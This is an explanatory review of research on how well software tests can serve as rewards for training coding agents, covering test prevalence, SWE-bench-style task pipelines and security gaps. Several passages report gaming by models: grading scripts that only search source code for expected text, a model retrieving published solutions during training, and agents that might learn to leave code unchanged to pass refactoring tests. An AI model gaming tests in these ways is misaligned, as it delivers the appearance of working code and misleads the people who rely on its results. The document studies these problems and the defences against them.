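An agent often writes both a change and the tests for it. If it has misunderstood the task, the tests may repeat the mistake. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured a related effect in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*. They gave 11 language models functions containing real bugs from Java projects, asked for tests, and ran those tests on both the faulty code and the developers' fixed version.

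One of these functions checks whether two pieces of text are equal. It should return true even if Java stores them as different types, but the faulty version returns false. A model that saw the faulty version wrote a test that expects the wrong answer, which amounts to this:

```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The results depended on what the models saw:

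| What the model sees | Tests that expect the faulty behaviour | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A description that the model wrote from the faulty code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| The description and the faulty code | 3.80% | 3.17% |

Models shown faulty code were about eight times as likely to write a test that accepts the bug as correct behavior, and about a third as likely to write one that exposes it. Models that reason at length before answering were misled more often (4.61%) than those that answer directly (2.94%). Showing models a description instead of the code helped, but showing them both made little difference.

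Most of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code, so the main danger is a suite that omits the input that would expose the fault. Coverage may not reveal that gap. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage measured on faulty code is a poor predictor of whether generated tests will detect the fault.

People wrote the bugs in this experiment, so it measures the effect of seeing faulty code, not of having written it. An agent testing its own patch may do worse, because any misreading of the task can affect both the patch and the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen cite earlier work in which models alternated between writing code and writing tests, and tests based on their own faulty code could reinforce the fault. Such a test also fails when someone corrects the code.

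## How much programming work has tests good enough for rewards

Nobody has directly measured how much programming work has tests that could serve as rewards. Researchers have separately measured how many projects have tests, how many changes come with tests, how often those tests can be run on another computer, and how often their results are correct. Nearly all of this evidence comes from public projects on GitHub, so it may not hold for private code.

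### Projects with tests

*Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) compares five groups of 335 GitHub repositories. The first group contains projects that their creators describe as vibe-coded, meaning that they told an AI tool what the program should do and reviewed little of the code. The control group contains random repositories with similar languages, ages, lengths of history and numbers of stars. The other three groups come from GitHub's most-starred projects.

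| Group | Has test files | Median number of test files, where there are any | Automated checks mention tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe-coded | 52.8% | 13 | 30% |
| Control | 57.0% | 15 | 41% |
| Recently popular | 88.4% | 234.5 | 76% |
| Popular | 91.6% | 255 | 81% |
| Very popular | 94.6% | 327 | 85% |

The small difference between the vibe-coded projects and the control group could easily be chance. Popular projects differ from the control group far more. Nearly all of them have tests, and they typically have 15 to 20 times as many test files. SWE-bench and SWE-Gym both draw on popular projects, so their tests are probably better than those of an ordinary project.

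The share of vibe-coded projects with tests rose from 43% of those created in 2025 to 57% of those created in 2026, possibly because coding agents now often write tests to check their own work. Hora and colleagues identified tests by file name, so they may have missed tests inside ordinary source files, and they did not assess the quality of the tests.

Older surveys disagree widely about how many projects have tests. In 2013, Kochhar and colleagues found tests in about 62% of more than 20,000 open-source projects, after excluding trivial ones. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) found test files in only 17% of about 82,000 projects, nearly half of which were very small. It found them in 8% of the very small projects and 67% of the large ones, so the choice of projects probably explains much of the difference between the surveys.

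A project can also have tests that run only a small part of its code. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) found test suites in all the mature projects it examined, but coverage figures for only 14 of them, which averaged 65.6%. Some of these figures came from coverage badges that the projects display, so the average may be too high for mature projects in general. *Automating Test Case Identification in Java Open Source Projects on GitHub* (2021) cites an earlier analysis of 100 large Java projects, in which 31% had coverage above 50% and only 8% above 75%.

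### Changes that come with a test

The largest count of changes with tests comes from *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026). Its initial dataset had 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories, and 8.6 million of those pull requests (29%) added or changed a test. Many of the others probably didn't need one, because they changed only documentation or settings.

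The share of pull requests that change a test is higher among those that change program code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,387 pull requests in which AI agents changed Java or Python code. About half (49.6%) also changed a test. Among the 3,038 that maintainers merged, 44% did. The share also depends on the kind of work. In the data that Haque and colleagues analysed, the agent Codex changed a test file in 55% of its pull requests for new features but only 36% of those for bug fixes.

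A change without a new test may still be safe if existing tests run the changed code. Dipongkor and colleagues measured how much of the changed code existing tests run, using whole test suites on 1,877 merged pull requests after removing any tests the agent had written. The existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 65% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines.

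The Python figure is surprisingly low. Python normally executes a function definition when it loads the file, but more than half of the new definitions didn't run either, so the tests never loaded many of the changed files. In both languages, the tests covered error handling least, missing more than 80% of the new lines in blocks that catch errors.

Counting the agents' own tests overstates how much they helped. Among pull requests with test changes, they raised the average coverage of changed lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But only 36% of these Java pull requests and 22% of the Python ones gained any coverage. When Java pull requests gained none, it was often because existing tests already ran every changed line. In Python, agents more often added tests that ran code other than what they had just changed.

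### From pull requests to runnable tasks

Even if a change has a suitable test, a training program needs an environment in which to run it, with the right versions of the programming language and of every library. Several groups have built pipelines that turn pull requests into runnable tasks:

- Jimenez and colleagues set up the environments for SWE-bench by hand.
- Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, had a language model write installation instructions for Python projects.
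- *SWE-Bench++* (2025) covers several languages and starts from templates.
- SWE-rebench V2 covers 20 languages and uses an agent that tries commands and reads the errors.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, trained a model specially for the job.

| Collection | Pull requests at the start | Candidates with tests | Runnable tasks | Share of candidates that became tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
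| SWE-bench | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 20% |
| SWE-rebench | about 10 million | about 153,000 | 21,336 | 14% |
| SWE-Bench++ | – | 137,048 | 28,513 | 21% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 29.5 million | 583,809 | 32,079 | 5% |
| SWE-Universe | 33.3 million | about 1 million | 717,122 | 76% |

Only 2.5% of the pull requests collected for SWE-bench became tasks, and 0.1% of those collected for SWE-rebench V2. In SWE-rebench V2, most of the rest were excluded for reasons other than bad tests. 71% of the pull requests had no test changes, and 91% of those that did were excluded because they weren't linked to an issue. Badertdinov and colleagues later recovered more than 120,000 further tasks by having a model write the missing task descriptions. They also left out many smaller repositories to save computing time.

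The pipeline next loses the repositories whose environments it can't rebuild. The agent for SWE-rebench V2 got the tests running in about 20% of repositories, with one attempt at each. It typically failed because it chose the wrong version of a tool, lacked a system library or needed a password for a private package. To see how much depends on the agent, Badertdinov and colleagues tried it on 103 projects that people had already set up. The best version of the agent succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten, so a failed setup is weak evidence about a project's tests.

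The 76% for SWE-Universe supports the same conclusion. Its agent could switch between the faulty and the repaired code, check whether its grading script distinguished them, and revise the script if it didn't. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, the agent succeeded on 85% of those in Python but 57.5% of those in C or C++.

A task in SWE-Universe doesn't always show that the project had a usable test, because the agent could write a new one if the developers' tests were hard to start. General-purpose models also took shortcuts, writing some scripts that only searched the source code for the expected text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that distinguished the two versions for 85% of the benchmark's pull requests, or 78% when such scripts were excluded. Chen and colleagues used a model to detect and reject them.

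Some candidates fail because of their tests. In SWE-bench, problems with installing the project or running its tests generally removed about half of the candidates. Most of the other rejected candidates had no fail-to-pass test or stopped on a missing name. The share of candidates kept ranged from 7% for pylint to 52% for requests, a library for fetching web pages. Unstable tests were a minor problem in SWE-rebench V2, where 2.9% of the remaining tasks gave different results across three identical runs.

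Each environment in SWE-rebench V2 must fit in a single container, a sealed package with a program and everything it needs. This excludes systems that depend on several services or an external database. Such systems may have good tests, but running those tests thousands of times during training would be harder and more expensive.

### A rough estimate

The best evidence on how often runnable tests give the right verdict is the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang, Xu and colleagues. They found no test that rejects correct fixes in 910 of the 2,001 tasks they judged. On a sample of audited tasks, they then looked for wrong patches among those that had passed. Of 432 tasks with at least one passing patch, 208 had no confirmed false positive. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough figure for tasks with neither fault:

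```text
910 / 2,001 ≈ 45%
208 / 432   ≈ 48%
0.455 × 0.481 ≈ 22%
```

Multiplying the two shares assumes that the 432 tasks are typical of the 910. They may not be, because the sample had fixed shares of easy and hard tasks and the 432 include only tasks that the model solved at least once. The calculation does not require the two faults to be independent, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues looked for false positives only in tasks that had already survived the first check or had a repaired text. Independence would be doubtful, since a vague issue could lead to both faults.

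Other assumptions bias the result in both directions:

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong | Effect on the 22% |
|---|---|---|
| The audit identified unfair tests correctly | The researchers' own spot check disagreed with some of its suspicions. Counting only verdicts that both auditing models confirmed gives 25%. | Too low |
| The confirmed false positives are really wrong | Two of the researchers, working separately, agreed on 10 and 12 of 15. | Too low |
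| The audit found every wrong patch | It counted only patches that broke existing behaviour, and 37% of passing patches remained undetermined. | Too high |
| One small model's patches reveal the weak tests | There were only about four distinct passing patches per task, and more would expose more gaps. | Too high |
| Other models make similar mistakes | A stronger model may submit fewer wrong patches, but its mistakes may be harder to detect. | Unclear |
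| Other projects have similar tests | The tasks in SWE-Gym come from 11 popular Python repositories. | Too high for most projects |

The 22% figure is probably too high for programming in general, because the errors that raise it seem larger than the errors that lower it. The undetermined patches alone outnumber the confirmed false positives, and ordinary projects have far fewer tests than popular ones.

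The estimate also covers only changes that have tests. If 22% held for the 29% of pull requests with a test change, about 6% of all pull requests would come with tests that show neither fault. This calculation ignores failed environments, since more effort can fix many of them. The 6% understates how often tests can help, because existing tests sometimes cover a change that adds none, but it shows that public code is far from a ready supply of accurate rewards.

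A test suite with faults can still be useful for training. In the Arctic-SWE project, a model improved considerably on unmodified tasks from a collection whose tests are known to accept some wrong patches. Developers can also repair tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to fix 588 tasks with unfair tests, mostly by adding the missing requirement to the task's text, and succeeded with 184. Including those 184 tasks would raise the 22% to about 26%.

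Even accurate tests can reward an agent for finding the answer elsewhere. *The Verification Horizon* describes training runs in which a model retrieved a published solution in 4% of its attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The Qwen Team responded by filtering the tasks and monitoring the agent's actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks resolved through such shortcuts fell from 29% to under 1%.

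### Requirements that ordinary tests rarely check

The SWE-Gym audit checked whether a patch does what the issue describes without breaking anything. Software also has to be secure, fast enough, pleasant to use and easy to change, and issues rarely mention these requirements.

Security is the best measured of them. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that human programmers first wrote with a security flaw and later repaired. An agent has to write each feature from a description that doesn't mention security. Both the flawed and repaired versions pass a task's functional tests (67 on average), but only the repaired version passes its security tests (between three and four on average).

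One of the paper's examples is Django's `verify_password` function, which checks a password at login. The flawed version returned sooner for accounts without a usable password than for others. An attacker could time the responses to find out which accounts existed. The returned value was correct, so a test that checks only that value could not detect the flaw.

The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57% of the tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so 79% of its functionally correct solutions were vulnerable. That share is much higher than one would expect in ordinary work, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human programmer had already implemented insecurely, and the model dates from 2025. Still, the experiment shows that code can pass dozens of tests and have a serious flaw.

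Telling the agents what kind of weakness to avoid made their code more secure, but reduced the share of working solutions by about seven percentage points. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) found a similar gap between working and secure code on different tasks. Two of its agents solved about 40% of the tasks with working code, but only about 9% with code that was also secure.

Tests can measure speed, but Qi, Li and colleagues found that agents' attempts to make programs more efficient seldom come with a performance test. A function that compares every item in a list with every other item takes no noticeable time on the ten items in a typical test, but on a million items it makes about a trillion comparisons, which can take hours. A test can set a time limit, but the same program runs at different speeds on different machines, so a strict limit causes random failures and a loose one misses real slowdowns.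 Badertdinov and colleagues hope to add speed and memory use, among other things, to their rewards.

To judge the appearance of web pages, the Qwen Team replaced tests with a language model that scores separate criteria, including layout, visual quality and ease of use. A judge that read only the source code tended to reward longer code, so the team developed one that opens the page in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. This judge is harder to fool, but its scores still depend on a model's judgment.

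Maintainability is even harder to test, because poor code causes problems only when someone has to change it later. FrontierCode can score some aspects of code quality, but only because maintainers wrote detailed requirements for each task.

### Paid freelance work

Most of these collections use open-source projects, whose contributors are often volunteers. *SWE-Lancer* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses paid work. It contains 1,488 tasks that the company Expensify posted on the freelance site Upwork and that paid $1 million in total. The tasks range from small bug fixes to features worth thousands of dollars.

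In 764 of the tasks, together worth about $415,000, the model has to change the code. OpenAI graded these with end-to-end tests, which operate the whole application in a browser, rather than relying on the project's existing unit tests. Professional engineers wrote the tests, and other engineers checked them. For a payment bug, such a test might log in, enter an expense and confirm that the right amount appears. A patch that fixes one function but leaves a button needed for those steps broken would fail.

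The other 724 tasks, worth about $585,000, have no tests of this kind. The model reads several freelancers' proposals for solving a problem and must pick the one the company's manager picked. This makes grading easy, but a different proposal might have worked just as well. The choice also depends on judgments about cost, risk and style that a test of the finished program could not fully capture.

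SWE-Lancer shows that paid experts can write good tests for commercial work, but not how often such work already has them. Its tasks also all come from one company with a public code repository, so it is a poor guide to freelance programming in general.

### Which work tests suit best

No study ranks kinds of programming work by how well tests can judge them, but the evidence suggests a rough order. Tests work best when something other than the new program already determines the right output:

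| Kind of work | What can judge the result | What tests are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Porting a program to another language | The original program, run on the same inputs | Mistakes in the original, and inputs that nobody tries |
| Converting files to another format | Established programs that read the format | Details that those programs ignore |
| Speeding up a program without changing its output | The old version's output and a clock | Unusual inputs, and code that is hard to read |
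| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | The old version's behaviour | Whether the code has become any better |
| Fixing a bug that someone can reproduce | A fail-to-pass test and the existing suite | Related cases that the issue doesn't mention |
| Adding a feature | Tests of the written requirements | Unwritten requirements, such as security |
| Designing an interface | Users, or a model with written criteria | Much of how it looks and feels |
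| Answering a vague request | The person who made it | Nearly everything, until that person decides what they want |

For a port, the original program gives the expected output for any input, so a developer can generate as many tests as there is time to run. Someone who translates the February function from Python to Rust can compare the two versions for every year from 1 to 9999. Larger programs have too many inputs for that, but random tests can at least bound the failure rate on inputs of the same kind. The comparison also counts the original's mistakes as correct, so if the Python function is wrong for 2100, a Rust version that gets 2100 right will fail.

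File converters can also be tested by converting a file to the new format and back, then comparing the result with the original. This catches lost data, but a converter that does nothing in either direction would pass too. Opening the converted file in a second program that reads the new format would catch that failure.

Refactoring has a similar problem. Tests can confirm that the program still behaves as before, but a patch that changes nothing also passes them. A model rewarded only for passing tests could therefore learn to leave the code unchanged. For speed-ups, timing the program solves this problem, because a patch that changes nothing doesn't make it faster.

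These well-suited kinds of work seem to be a small part of what agents do in public projects. Dipongkor and colleagues began with 7,191 Python pull requests from agents, of which 6% were labeled as refactoring and under 1% as performance work. New features made up 32% and bug fixes 25%. Ports and file conversions have no separate label, so they may be counted as new features. Developers may also give agents different work in private code.

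Nobody can write a correct test for a vague request until someone settles what the request means. If a manager asks for a less confusing settings page, one programmer might remove half the options and another might add explanations. The Qwen Team points out that people often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. For such work, the team trained models on users' reactions to what the agent had done, and scores on one private benchmark rose by 13.3 percentage points. These reactions come from the people who made the requests, but they are available only after someone has used the result.
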